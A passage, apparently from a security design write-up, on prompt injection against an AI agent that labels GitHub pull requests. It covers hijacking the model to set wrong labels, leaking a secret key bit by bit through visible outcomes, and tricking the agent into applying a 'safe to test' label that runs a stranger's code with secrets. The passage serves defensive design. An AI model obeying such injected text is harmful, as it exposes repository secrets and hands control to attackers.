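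A contributor who hijacks the model completely can get the wrong label or make the job fail. Anyone with a GitHub account can see which of the four possible outcomes occurred, so each run could reveal at most two bits. In a public repository where the model reads only public text, this reveals nothing private. If the model could also read a 128-bit key, an attacker could in theory extract it with 64 pull requests, which is a reason to keep private data out of the first job even when its output is this small.

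Which labels are on the list matters as much as the check. The repository could also have a workflow that runs a contributor's code with secrets once a pull request is labeled "safe to test". If that label were on the list, a stranger could write text that leads the agent to apply it, and the stranger's code would then run with access to the secrets.
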